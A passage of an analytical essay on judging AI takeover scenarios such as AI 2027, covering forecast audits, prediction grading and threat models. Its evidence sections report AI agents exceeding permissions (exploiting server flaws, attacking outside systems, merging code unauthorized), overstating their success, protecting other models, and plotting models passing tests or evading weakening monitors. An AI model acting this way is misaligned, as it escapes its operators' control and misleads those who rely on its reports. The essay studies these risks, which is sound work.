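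Anyone who assigns probabilities to a set of scenarios should make sure the probabilities add up properly, preferably by applying a fixed rule. Tetlock's foxes adjusted their own figures and still lost accuracy, but *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy* reports that statistically correcting each analyst's probabilities to make them consistent, then averaging them across analysts, cut the average error by 61 percent. A group that studies takeover scenarios could do this with a spreadsheet.

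Stating the probability of each step would help readers avoid the conjunction fallacy. In *Burdensome Details*, Yudkowsky advises readers to be wary of the word "and" in a forecast and to cut the probability substantially whenever they see it, by at least a factor of four in the Polish case. This is a good habit, but the right reduction varies, because some added events are almost certain once the earlier ones have happened. Figures from the writer would help more. The AI Futures Project objects that it is awkward to write "Then, with 38% probability, the United States nationalizes AGI" in the middle of a story, but the figure could go in the margin. For example, a note beside Agent-4's goals could give the team's probability for them, which was 10 or 20 percent by Lifland's account.

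Writers can also mark how confident they are in each part. *AI 2027* does some of this with footnotes, expandable boxes and supplements. But a reader absorbed in the plot is unlikely to open a supplement, so a warning in the main text would probably reach more people. It could appear where the story reaches 2027, since the forecast is less well grounded from that point. The proposed experiment could test this by adding the warning to some copies of the story.

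General training may also help. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) found in *Developing expert political judgment* that less than an hour of training in avoiding common biases made forecasters 6 to 11 percent more accurate than untrained forecasters. Those forecasters were predicting geopolitical events whose outcomes were soon known. Readers of takeover stories get no such feedback on their estimates of the final outcome, so it is harder for them to tell whether the training has worked.

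## How to check whether the steps of a story are technically plausible

A reader who avoids these biases still has to decide whether AI systems could do what a story describes. Researchers can't test a whole takeover, but they can test some of its steps, and by the end of 2026 they had evidence on several. It is easy to make too much of this evidence, because an AI that breaks a rule during a test, as AIs do in many takeover stories, may still be far from doing what those stories require.

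### A procedure in four parts

Checking a story means listing its necessary steps, stating each as a testable claim, finding the best evidence for and against it, and noting what cannot yet be tested.

The list of necessary steps is usually much shorter than the plot. One way to make it is to remove an event and ask whether the ending still follows. For example, the theft of Agent-2 in *AI 2027* isn't necessary, because DeepCent could also stay close to OpenBrain through its own research.

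A testable claim specifies a kind of system, a task and a result. "Agent-4 turns against its makers" is too vague to test, but a researcher could ask how often a model helping to train its successor secretly changes the work, unprompted, to suit its own preferences. Anthropic has published case studies of AI agents that altered records or mislabeled a transcript, and describes such cases as "concrete anchor points for otherwise-abstract threat models". Once developers have an example, they can measure how often similar failures happen.

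A test supports a step in a story only if it measures what that step requires. If researchers tell a model to deceive them, they learn whether it can, but most stories also need the AI to do so unprompted. The test may also be poor, and Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) warns that good ones are hard to build. Results may also fail to carry over to real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, studied six models on long tasks in which an agent meets a warning or a restriction and has to decide what to do. The tests made all six look less safe than they were in comparable real work. Telling a model that it was in a test made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and a wrong description moved the results in the opposite direction from a correct one.

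In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the pseudonymous writer cheema (2026) notes that in 43 percent of audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found internal signs that the model thought it was being tested and let this shape a real choice. But Anthropic gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, so readers can't tell which way to correct the audit.

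Some claims will remain out of reach, because they concern systems that nobody has built or because a full test would cause the harm itself. It is better to write "untested" beside such a step than to give it a probability that looks like a measurement. Here is how the race ending of *AI 2027* might look after this exercise:

| Necessary step | Testable claim | Available evidence | Out of reach for now |
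|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | AI will soon complete coding projects that take people months or years | Trends in the length of tasks AI can do | How fast AI improves once it does all the research |
| Unsanctioned action | AI agents do things their operators haven't permitted | Incidents and tests | Whether a far more capable AI would pursue its own goal for months |
| Avoiding detection | Monitors miss serious misbehavior | Tests of monitoring | Whether people could catch an AI much smarter than its monitors |
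| Cooperation | AI systems act together against their operators | Incidents and case studies | Whether two superintelligences would keep a bargain |
| Physical power | AI-run industry can do without people, and defenses fail | Industrial records, tests of defenses | The result of an attack by a superintelligence |

### The pace of progress in *AI 2027*

Fast progress has been checked more thoroughly than the other steps. In June 2025, titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a long audit of the timelines forecast that accompanies *AI 2027* and of the forecast's code. The forecast estimates when a "superhuman coder" will arrive, meaning an AI that can do a company's coding as well as its best engineers, but much faster and more cheaply. It relies on METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, where a task's length is the time a human would need for it. The forecast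 uses the length at which AI succeeds 80 percent of the time, which was about 15 minutes in early 2025.

The two main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, gave roughly a 40 percent chance to a "superexponential" curve, in which each doubling of the task length takes 10 percent less time than the one before. The write-up described this curve only in words, so titotal derived an equation for it.

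Let H₀ be the task length at the start, T₀ the time the first doubling takes, and a the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. The doublings take T₀, then T₀(1 − a), then T₀(1 − a)², and so on. The first n of them together take

t = T₀ × [1 + (1 − a) + (1 − a)² + … + (1 − a)ⁿ⁻¹] = T₀ × [1 − (1 − a)ⁿ] / a

Rearranging gives (1 − a)ⁿ = 1 − at/T₀. Taking logarithms gives the number of doublings by time t:

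n = ln(1 − at/T₀) / ln(1 − a)

The task length after n doublings is H₀ × 2ⁿ, which is the same as H₀ × e^(n ln 2). Putting in the expression for n gives

H(t) = H₀ × (1 − at/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

The forecasters' central values were T₀ = 4.5 months and a = 0.1. With these, the formula becomes approximately H₀ × (1 − t/45)^(−6.58), with t in months. At 45 months the bracket reaches zero, and raising zero to a negative power means dividing by zero, so the task length becomes infinite. The curve therefore fits infinitely many doublings into T₀/a = 45 months. After that date the formula gives nonsense, such as the complex number titotal got for 2030.

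The table compares this curve with an ordinary exponential, in which every doubling takes 4.5 months. Neither column includes the speedup from AI helping with research, which the full model added.

| Months from the start | Each doubling 10% shorter | Every doubling 4.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| 12 | 1.9 hours | 1.6 hours |
| 24 | 38 hours | 10 hours |
| 36 | About 5 working years | 64 hours |
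| 42 | About 6,800 working years | 161 hours |
| 45 | Infinite | 256 hours |

H₀ doesn't appear in T₀/a, so the date when the superexponential curve reaches infinity doesn't depend on how capable AI is at the start. Suppose AI in early 2025 could only do tasks that take a person 15 nanoseconds instead of 15 minutes, which is 60 billion times shorter. On the ordinary exponential, this would delay any later milestone by more than 13 years. On the superexponential curve, it would delay the arrival of tasks worth a month and a half of work by only about 15 months. A Reddit user tried the same change in the team's full simulation, which also includes slower curves. The median date moved to 2035, but the most likely date was still the middle of 2026.

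The curve also obscures how much the forecasters disagreed. Jurkovic thought a superhuman coder would need to handle tasks a month and a half long, while Lifland thought the tasks would need to be ten years long. These lengths differ 80-fold, but the curve reaches them only about eight months apart.

Titotal accepted that a formula that eventually breaks down can still be a good approximation for a few years, and the model stopped using the curve once AI reached the required task length. But the forecasters still needed a reason to prefer this curve to others. They argued that going from one-week to one-year tasks may require fewer new skills than going from one-hour to one-week tasks. Titotal doubted this because AI learns from examples, and there are far fewer worked examples of year-long projects. METR's data had only 11 points, too few to show which curve was right. Titotal fitted two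 curves with three adjustable numbers each, and they matched the past data almost equally well. By 2030, one reached infinity and the other reached tasks of a few months.

The audit also found problems elsewhere in the model. When titotal ran it backward, it implied that AI research in 2025 was about two-thirds faster than in 2022, although Jurkovic had estimated that AI sped it up by 3 to 30 percent. The team preferred another version of the model, which started from the date when AI would match the best human experts on RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. The write-up fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores to predict that date, but the code instead used dates the forecasters entered themselves. Jurkovic's most likely date was earlier than any date in the range the curve suggested. Titotal first called this a falsehood, then apologized after finding the forecasters' dates in one of the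 write-up's tables. Finally, a graph that the team had shared widely as the prediction of *AI 2027* did not come from the model.

### What the forecasters changed

Lifland replied for himself and Kokotajlo. They awarded titotal a $500 bounty and agreed that the graph misrepresented the model. They also withdrew an argument for the superexponential curve that, as titotal had noticed, counted against the curve, but they kept the curve itself. They defended using judgment where data is missing, because the forecast would otherwise leave out important factors. They said that even someone who rejected the curve but accepted their other choices should give superhuman coders more than a 10 percent chance of arriving by the end of 2027. Lifland at first wrote that the critique wouldn't change their median much, but later added that it might.

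That December, the team replaced the model. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. With Lifland's central values, the date for a superhuman coder moved from January 2027 to December 2031, for these reasons:

| Change to the model | Approximate delay |
|---|---|
| New estimates, mostly about the trend in task length | 1 year |
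| Less help from AI before it can automate coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in computing power and staff | 1 year |
| Experiments need computing power as well as labor | 1 year |

Much of the two-year change came from correcting a mistake about research. In the old model, if AI doubled the pace of research, software would improve twice as fast forever. But good ideas get harder to find, so the same effort gradually produces less progress. The old code also had a bug that exaggerated how much AI would help in the meantime.

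The largest correction was to how the model handled AI's help with research, which titotal had criticized. But the model kept the superexponential curve, the audit's main target, and the curve still greatly affects the forecast. Kokotajlo calculated that with an ordinary exponential and his other settings unchanged, full automation of coding would come in 2034, five years later than with the superexponential. If the exponential followed the faster trend since 2024, the date would be 2030. The AI Futures Project says that data supports only some of the model's values and that the rest are guesses.

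The team's broader defense is that a flawed model is better than none. Lifland called theirs the "least bad" available and invited others to improve on it. Publishing the model let titotal find its mistakes, which nobody could have done with an unexplained hunch. Another defender argued that people who ignore a flawed forecast are also betting on the future, usually by assuming that their current plans will turn out fine. Titotal wanted plans that work under extreme uncertainty, but the defender doubted that many exist in AI policy, since the best career or law for 2027 may be a poor one for 2055.

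These are good reasons to build models, but weaker reasons to trust a particular date. One commenter said that a forecaster who picks a sensitive curve and then values that feel right might as well draw the graph by hand. METR also had a simpler model, an ordinary exponential fitted to its own data. By titotal's estimate, it reached Jurkovic's threshold in 2031 and Lifland's in 2035. It left out AI's help with research, which could make its dates too late, but readers could see exactly what it assumed.

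The audit doesn't show that progress will be slow, because a bad model can still produce an accurate date. The team later moved its dates earlier again. Comparing the predictions in *AI 2027* with events also doesn't show whether its model justified them.

### Acting without permission, avoiding detection and cooperating

In 2026, AI agents fairly often did things nobody had authorized. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Claude used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form it shouldn't have, and got around restrictions on data and on its own tools. Anthropic judged the real-world impact minimal.

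More serious cases had come to light in the summer. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that some of Anthropic's most powerful models gained unauthorized access to outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Anthropic and a testing partner had misunderstood each other and left the test environment connected to the internet. The models may have thought everything they attacked was part of a simulation, though this may not fully explain their behavior. When Anthropic edited a transcript to make it clearer that the setting was real, Claude Mythos 5 still attacked, while acknowledging that real harm was more likely.

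Ordinary users also see such behavior. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misbehavior in a small share of them. For example, agents overstated their success in about 2 percent of sessions, and some merged changes into a project's main code without authorization.

All this is good evidence that AI agents will use means their operators haven't permitted. Agent-4 also spends months pursuing a goal that nobody gave it, against the company's interests. In the summer incidents, according to Anthropic, the models never stopped working on their assigned exercises, though they sometimes tried to abandon them, and they didn't conceal what they had done. In its October review of Anthropic's risk report, METR also judged the present danger low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. An incident would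 resemble the story much more closely if an AI took unauthorized actions that didn't help with its assigned task and kept returning to them in later sessions.

*Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), written for the UK AI Security Institute, reports that many of the properties that let people catch a misbehaving AI agent are weakening, some faster than expected. This makes it more plausible that OpenBrain would miss a plot by Agent-4. It is not evidence that Agent-4 would plot, because an AI can become harder to monitor without having anything to hide.

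There is less evidence on whether AI agents cooperate with each other. According to Anthropic, each of the summer incidents involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to coordinate with other agents. But Anthropic lists protecting another model as a motive that can lead an AI agent to go against a user's instructions.

An AI can protect another model without conspiring with it, because the other model may do nothing in return. In *AI 2027*, copies of Agent-4 work together toward a shared goal, and the American and Chinese AIs later make a deal against both governments. Researchers would have to test something closer to this by seeing whether agents keep an agreement with one another when doing so makes them do worse on their own tasks.

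### Factories and supply chains

How fast an AI could gain physical power depends partly on machines, materials and construction, which tests of AI models don't measure. In *AI 2027*, the special economic zones make a million robots a month by the end of 2028. If they started that year at 10,000 a month, production would have to grow a hundredfold in 12 months, doubling about every 1.8 months. Engineers could compare this rate with the fastest recorded growth in production of similarly complex machines. They would have to make the same comparison for motors, batteries and chips, because a shortage of any of these parts would limit robot production.

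The ending may not depend on the exact pace, but it does require an industry that can keep running without people. If an AI had a million robots but still relied on human miners, electricians and repair crews, killing those people would also stop its own computers. A checker could trace a few essential parts back to the mine and count the stages at which people still do the work. Sable's story at least addresses the problem, because Sable keeps most people alive until robots can replace them.

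### Whether people could defend themselves

The last part of physical power to check is whether the AI could win. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, questioned this in *My response to AI 2027* (2025). He set aside whether AI would advance so quickly and whether it would be misaligned, and objected that the leading AI in the scenario's race ending gains almost godlike powers while everyone else's defenses barely improve. The same story has cures for cancer and aging by 2029, and he argued that if technology advances that far, people should have much better protection too.

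Buterin proposed defending against a biological attack with cleaner indoor air, sensors that quickly detect infections, and ways to strengthen the immune system. His rough guess was that these might cut the spread of an airborne disease by factors of 4, 3 and 1.5, or 18 in all. If each infected person would otherwise infect 15 others, they would then infect fewer than one on average, and the outbreak would die out. An attacker could look for whatever the defenses miss, and Buterin accepted that such a war would still be extremely dangerous. But he thought the defenses only had to make an attack likely to partly fail, because an AI that already held a powerful position would then have a strong reason not to risk it.

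People can defend themselves against the leading AI only if three conditions hold: local authorities that aren't its puppets run physical security, it can't disable everyone's computer defenses at once, and it doesn't control information so completely that nobody tries to prepare. Buterin was unsure about the first condition and more hopeful than most people about the other two. He argued that developers could use AI to find the flaws in their software before releasing it. He added that if millions of superintelligent copies couldn't write secure code for the systems that keep people alive, superintelligence must be weaker than *AI 2027* supposes. He also thought an AI loyal to its user could help that person resist persuasion, and that in a short crisis it might be enough for the main decision-makers to have one.

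Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, granted much of this, including that a rival company with an aligned superintelligence could prepare defenses against any particular attack, and that a real conflict would probably be messier than the story's sudden end. He replied that in the race ending, nobody learns how to make AI loyal to anyone, so there is no trustworthy AI to build the defenses. Those in charge would ask the misaligned AI to do it, and it could visibly fund many good projects while neglecting the few that mattered. He added that secure power grids wouldn't save France if it then had to fight the combined robot armies of the United States and China.

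Tom Davidson was more optimistic and suggested that human experts list the 50 defenses they find most promising, then compare their list with the AI's. If the AI had missed an excellent idea, that would be some evidence that it was holding back. Kokotajlo doubted that OpenBrain's staff would ever agree that an omission was sinister. He also thought a six-month lead would probably be decisive, while Davidson thought it would matter little if a takeover required physical construction that takes years.

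Several independent AIs might not be enough to prevent a takeover. Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, pointed out that systems with entirely separate histories could all be misaligned, and might join forces and share the gains. Davidson asked why none of them would betray the others to humans for a reward. Finnveden favored offering such deals but thought people probably wouldn't offer enough or be able to tell which AI was telling the truth.

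Buterin's objection succeeds against the story as written, because *AI 2027* gives little reason why defenses would stand still while everything else advanced. In reply, Kokotajlo said he had imagined that the leading companies would absorb or crush their competitors during 2028, and he acknowledged that the race ending leaves this out. The ending therefore depends on an unstated concentration of power, a claim that economists and competition lawyers could examine without knowing anything about weapons.

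### Why the final steps are the hardest to check

Each step of a story depends on the earlier ones, so to judge the attack in 2030, a reader has to imagine the medicine, factories and armies that would exist after two years of superintelligence. Evidence about today's hospitals or computer networks becomes less useful as the story moves away from the present. Researchers may also lose some measurements of AI progress. Kokotajlo worried that METR would have to stop measuring task length by about 2027, because it is increasingly expensive to build long tasks and pay people to attempt them.

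The method of attack is also open-ended. Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, objected to Buterin that a misaligned superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any that humans can think of. This may be true, but it makes the claim impossible to refute, because if Buterin showed that ten methods would fail, Demski could reply that the AI would use an eleventh. Results that could not count against the claim cannot support it either, so it has to rest on the general argument about intelligence and power.

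Good behavior is also weak evidence if the AI would behave well whether or not it was plotting. Suppose someone gives a 10 percent chance that a model is secretly waiting to take over. A harmless model would pass a certain test 99 percent of the time, and a plotting model of modest ability would pass it half the time. If the model passes, the chance that it is plotting falls to about 5 percent. But if a much cleverer plotter might pass 95 percent of the time, the chance falls only to 9.6 percent. Agent-5, the AI in the story's last chapter, is that clever, and it serves its overseers loyally for as long as it needs them. Tests that are informative about today's models would therefore be much less informative about Agent-5.

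People can still check whether the conditions for the ending are coming about. Kokotajlo wrote that he would be more optimistic if several American companies stayed within three months of the leading AI even during an intelligence explosion, provided at least one of them had an aligned system. Anyone can follow the gap between companies, but finding out whether one of their systems is aligned is much harder.

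## How scenarios compare with what has happened since

Once the dates in a scenario have passed, readers can also compare its predictions with what happened. Counting the events that came true is a poor test, though, because a scenario could describe the right events in the right order and still get every date wrong.

### Scoring a story by its pace

The AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions* (2026) compares a detailed forecast with what has happened since. It first checks whether events are roughly following the path in the forecast. If they are, it estimates how fast, and speeds up or slows down the rest of the forecast to match.

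If real events move at p times the pace of a story, an event set m months after the story's publication should happen m/p months after publication. *AI 2027* came out in April 2025, and its takeoff, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, runs through 2027, about 21 to 32 months later. At a pace of 0.65, the takeoff would instead run from about 32 to 49 months after publication, or from late 2027 to mid-2029.

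A scenario that is slightly behind schedule early on can fall much further behind if the slower pace continues. *Checking in on AI-2027* (2025) found that everything the story had scheduled for August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September, and described progress as about a month behind. But about four months of the story had taken five, which is 0.8 times the scheduled pace. If that pace continued, events scheduled for January 2027 would come five months late.

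The method assumes that one speed fits the whole story. It also has no rule for deciding when events have diverged from the story, so the writers have to judge whether a missing event is late or will never happen.

### The record of *What 2026 looks like*

Kokotajlo's 2021 story runs to 2026, so almost all of it can now be compared with events. He wrote it more than a year before ChatGPT came out. In the story, AI companies earn enough in 2023 to recoup their training costs within about a year, and the United States and China fight over chips. By 2025, researchers care less about making models bigger than about letting them run longer in "bureaucracies", in which several AI components work together before giving an answer. Useful AI assistants arrive in 2026. All of this is close to what happened, and the bureaucracies are very similar to today's AI agents.

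Some events came earlier than Kokotajlo predicted. Astral Codex Ten notes that American limits on chip exports came in late 2022 instead of 2024, and that AI mastered the board game Diplomacy in 2022 instead of 2025. Kokotajlo correctly predicted that companies would build agents, but in his story they do this by training language models to play games such as Diplomacy, whereas real companies trained them on math, coding and web research.

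Kokotajlo's story was most wrong about propaganda. In it, political campaigns train models on polling data to shift people's opinions, and by 2026 the internet has split into territories ruled by the Western left, the Western right, the Chinese Communist Party and Putin. Mormons build a "Christian Coalition" internet with its own email and social network. When Collier (2026) asked him about this in *Before he wrote AI 2027, he predicted the world in 2026*, Kokotajlo agreed that he was probably wrong, though he thinks the effect of AI propaganda is very hard to measure. He had expected technology companies to keep pushing political discussion to the left, which would drive their opponents to build separate systems. Instead, many companies became more neutral or switched sides.

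He also expected new chip factories to open faster than they did. But he underestimated how many people would talk to chatbots, so he wasn't too optimistic about everything.

An outside reader graded 35 predictions from the story's first three years in *Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025):

| Year | Predictions | Fully right | Partly right or unclear | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 9 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
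| 2023 | 10 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 16 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The share of predictions that were fully right fell from 78 percent to 44 percent in two years. The grader felt that technical predictions did better than those about society. The grading took about an hour, relied mostly on intuition, and gave "the hype is building" the same weight as a figure for the computing power in the largest training run. Still, a record this good is hard to explain as luck, especially since the grader judged that every clearly wrong prediction had gone beyond what experts agreed on.

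People may have gone back to this story partly because its predictions proved fairly accurate. Kokotajlo wrote it for a workshop meant to produce many such stories, so a fair test of the method would grade the others too.

### The first grades for *AI 2027*

In early 2026, the AI Futures Project compared the 2025 part of *AI 2027* with events. It found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65 percent as fast as predicted, while most of the story's descriptions were on schedule.

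| Prediction for 2025 | In the story | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, by the middle of the year | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualized revenue | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June | October |
| Leading company's head start over American rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

The best SWE-bench score was 72 percent when the forecast began. It rose to 74.5 percent, compared with the predicted 85, so AI made about a fifth of the predicted 13-point gain. The final score is 88 percent of the predicted one mostly because of progress made before the forecast began.

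The length of coding tasks that AI could complete had grown at either 1.04 or 0.66 times the predicted pace, depending on which prediction is used. The higher figure compares actual progress with a typical run of the original model in which a superhuman coder arrives in March 2027. The lower figure compares it with the curve on the widely shared graph that misrepresented the model. Anyone who believed the graph would reasonably conclude that progress was well behind the prediction.

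The overall grade also depends on how the graders average the results. Seven of the 15 measurable predictions were about computing power. When the AI Futures Project averaged by category, so that computing power counted only once, it got between 58 and 66 percent. When it averaged the individual predictions, it got a mean of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. With the formula above, a pace of 0.84 would start the takeoff around May 2027, and a pace of 0.58 would start it 11 months later, around April 2028. The team preferred the lower average because it thinks the main uncertainty is how capable a given amount of computing power can make AI.

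One grade was low because, after writing the story, the team lowered its estimate of how much AI had helped researchers in early 2025. Its estimate for the end of 2025 was about the same as its original estimate for the start of the year, so AI's help could have grown as predicted from a lower starting point and still look far behind.

### Grades by other people

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, took part in the original timelines forecast and expected superhuman coders later than the others did. Its *AI 2027 Update* (April 2026) moved its date from 2032 to 2031, citing an "unnerving number of parallels" with the story. For example, Agent-1 in the story becomes a good hacker as a side effect of learning to code, and Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos Preview had gained its hacking ability in much the same way. OpenBrain also keeps Agent-2 to itself in the story, and Anthropic similarly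 gave Mythos Preview to only about 40 organizations.

Other parallels are looser. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain sidelines or fires employees who sympathize with AI safety. In February 2026, the US defense secretary designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after it refused some of the Pentagon's terms, and a judge later blocked the designation. Both involve punishment for concern about safety, but the government's fight with a leading AI company is nearly the opposite of their close relationship in the story. FutureSearch admits that it can't measure how many of a story's details were right. A reader who looks for parallels in a text this long will find some whether or not its account of the causes is correct.

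A list of predictions drawn up beforehand makes this harder. A tracker run by someone with no connection to the team follows 53 of them. After about a year, it rated 14 as confirmed, three as ahead of schedule, ten as on track and four as behind. Another 13 were just emerging, and nine could not yet be tested. The first three groups make up 51 percent of all the predictions but 87 percent of those with a clear verdict. The tracker also found that predictions about security and government were coming true earlier than those about AI's abilities, so a single estimate of speed may not fit the whole scenario.

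By August 2026, the authors' own grade for the pace had risen from 65 percent to 70–90 percent (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*). Some of the rise may reflect a change in what they counted, because they had removed older predictions, including the mid-2025 benchmark scores.

They also found that much of the story's section on mid-2026, "China Wakes Up", hadn't happened. As far as they knew, China had not merged its AI projects or made computing power an overriding priority. Even so, OpenBrain's fear of being overtaken would still make sense, because *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* estimates that Chinese models were about four months behind the best American ones, compared with six in the story.

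### The reversal of November 2026

Three months later, new evidence suggested that reality was ahead of the story on one important measure. After an 11-week investigation, METR estimated in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration.

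Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, calculated that AI was therefore making progress about 1.7 times as fast. (On a multiplicative scale, 80 percent of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74.) This was five months ahead of *AI 2027*, but the two figures aren't directly comparable, because this one covers overall progress and the story's multiplier covers only software research.

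The result was in line with the story, but the team's newer model had failed to predict it. In August, even with Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive on the team, the model gave less than a 4 percent chance that AI would be speeding up progress this much by November. The team looked for the cause of the error but reached no firm conclusion.

Its forecasts changed substantially. All the authors now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, unless companies deliberately slowed down. At roughly that point, a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. The authors also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI would be better than top experts at virtually everything before 2028.

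The forecast date for a superhuman AI researcher depended on how the trend was extended. Keeping only the model runs that matched the November estimate gave a median date of February 2027. Requiring the runs to also match a smaller speedup of 1.2 in May moved the date later. Simpler methods gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028.

The new estimate is uncertain too. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the total acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyzes the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. If AI accounted for 80 percent of an acceleration of 1.4, its contribution would be about 1.3 instead of 1.7, and the lead over the story would shrink or disappear. Outsiders can't easily tell which figure is best because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

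### Whether faster research leads to superintelligence

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) points out that if the acceleration compounds, extrapolating it leads to superintelligence within a year. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli (2026) replies that faster AI research is evidence only about AI research. Going from an AI that excels at research to one that beats top experts at nearly everything is a separate step.

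Many people who expect superintelligence later think progress will slow at this step. They think AI will need data from fields outside AI research, and that collecting it takes time however fast the researchers are. METR didn't study this bottleneck, so its report gives them no reason to change their minds about it. Tadepalli finds the bottleneck plausible but doesn't claim to have shown that it exists.

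The objection is sound. METR's report can change someone's estimate of when research will be automated, and they may then expect superintelligence earlier too. But it can't show how long the gap between the two will be. The AI Futures Project's model treats superintelligence as one more product of AI research, an assumption the November evidence didn't test.

Tadepalli also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. METR ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but not in the computing power used for experiments. If computing power for experiments grew at twice its usual rate, progress would be 1.24 times as fast without any extra help from AI. That would explain a little under a third of a doubling, so most of the doubling would still need another explanation. A company might also buy more computing power for experiments because AI has made its researchers more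 productive, so the two causes are hard to separate.

Staff surveys are weak evidence on this question. In informal polls at Anthropic, employees reported that AI sped up their work as much as 12-fold. Tadepalli calculates that even with a sevenfold speedup, the company should prefer losing 98 percent of its researchers to losing its best AI. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such a trade, the median answer was to give up 40 percent of their colleagues to keep the best AI, which suggests a speedup of only about 1.3 times. But OpenAI's question compared the best AI with an older model rather than with no AI, so this estimate is probably too low for AI's total effect.

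### How much early success counts for later steps

Most of the AI 2027 predictions that graders could check by late 2026 concern money, computing power and AI's abilities. The steps that lead to the takeover depend on other things, namely how training shapes Agent-4's goals and how ten committee members vote under pressure. High revenue in 2025 is not evidence that either step would happen as the scenario describes.

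Suppose a reader gives a 30 percent chance to fast progress that ends in takeover, 30 percent to fast progress that people keep under control, and 40 percent to slow progress. The story's early predictions have a 60 percent chance of coming true in either fast future and a 20 percent chance in the slow one. If they come true, the reader should raise each fast future to 41 percent and lower the slow one to 18 percent. Takeover has become more likely only because slow progress has become less likely. If progress is fast, the chance of takeover is still one in two.

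To change that figure, the reader needs evidence that is more likely in one fast future than in the other, such as whether companies stop using a model when they find signs that it is deceiving them.

A writer's good record is still some reason to take the later steps seriously, since it suggests good judgment. Kokotajlo told Collier, when asked how much his 2021 story should count in favor of *AI 2027*, "Certainly not zero, but not infinite either." He said *AI 2027* covers fewer years but more technological change. The 2021 story went from programs that predict text to agents, while *AI 2027* continues through new kinds of AI and an intelligence explosion. His record on technology is also weak evidence of his judgment about politics, and the 2021 story was most wrong about how companies and political groups would behave.

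### When publication changes events

A scenario can also affect the events it describes. If people heed its warning and prevent those events, its predictions will be wrong. The AI Futures Project partly avoids this problem by forecasting what would happen if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible. But if companies slow down, nobody will be able to tell whether those forecasts were right.

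A story about an AI race may also encourage companies and governments to race. The researcher Saffron Huang criticized *AI 2027* for making a frightening outcome look unavoidable, which she thought would make it more likely. If officials believe that whoever builds superintelligence first will control the future, they might well speed up its development. The effect would be hard to measure, because companies and governments already had strong reasons to race before the story came out.

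AI systems may learn from such stories too, since companies train them on text from the internet. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining* by training small language models from scratch on different texts about AI. They then had the models choose between an aligned and a misaligned action in thousands of situations. In one situation, taken from the passage in *AI 2027* where Agent-4 designs Agent-5, the model chooses whether to make its successor loyal to the developers' goals or to its own.

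The table shows how often the models chose the misaligned action. Some questions covered the same situations as the texts the researchers had added, and others covered new situations.

| Training text | Matching questions | New questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra text about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Extra text about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

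The extra text about misaligned AI had a small effect, and only on situations it covered, even with thousands of documents for each matching question. After the further training that turns a language model into an assistant, the model trained on this text chose misaligned actions less often than the one trained on ordinary text. Removing text about AI helped more, but this also removed news and research along with takeover stories, so the result doesn't show that the stories caused the misaligned behavior.

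One more story like *AI 2027* would therefore probably make little difference to how an AI behaves. Developers who are worried about the effect could add examples of well-behaved AI to the training data. This worked much better than removing text in Tice and colleagues' experiment, and it wouldn't require anyone to stop publishing scenarios.

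## How structured threat models describe AI takeover

Structured threat models describe general kinds of event, such as "containment fails", so one model can cover many stories. A dated scenario is more specific and can fall behind schedule, as parts of *AI 2027* have. Some threat models consist of a few numbered premises, and others are diagrams with dozens of branches. Several use methods that engineers developed for nuclear plants and aircraft, whose parts, unlike an AI attempting takeover, don't deliberately work against their operators.

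### Carlsmith's six premises

A premise chain is a list of claims that together lead to a conclusion. Analysts multiply the claims' probabilities, as they would for the steps of a story. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) sets out the best-known chain about AI takeover.

"Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" concerns AI systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans. They also understand fairly accurately what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

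| Premise, by 2070 | Probability if the earlier premises hold | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
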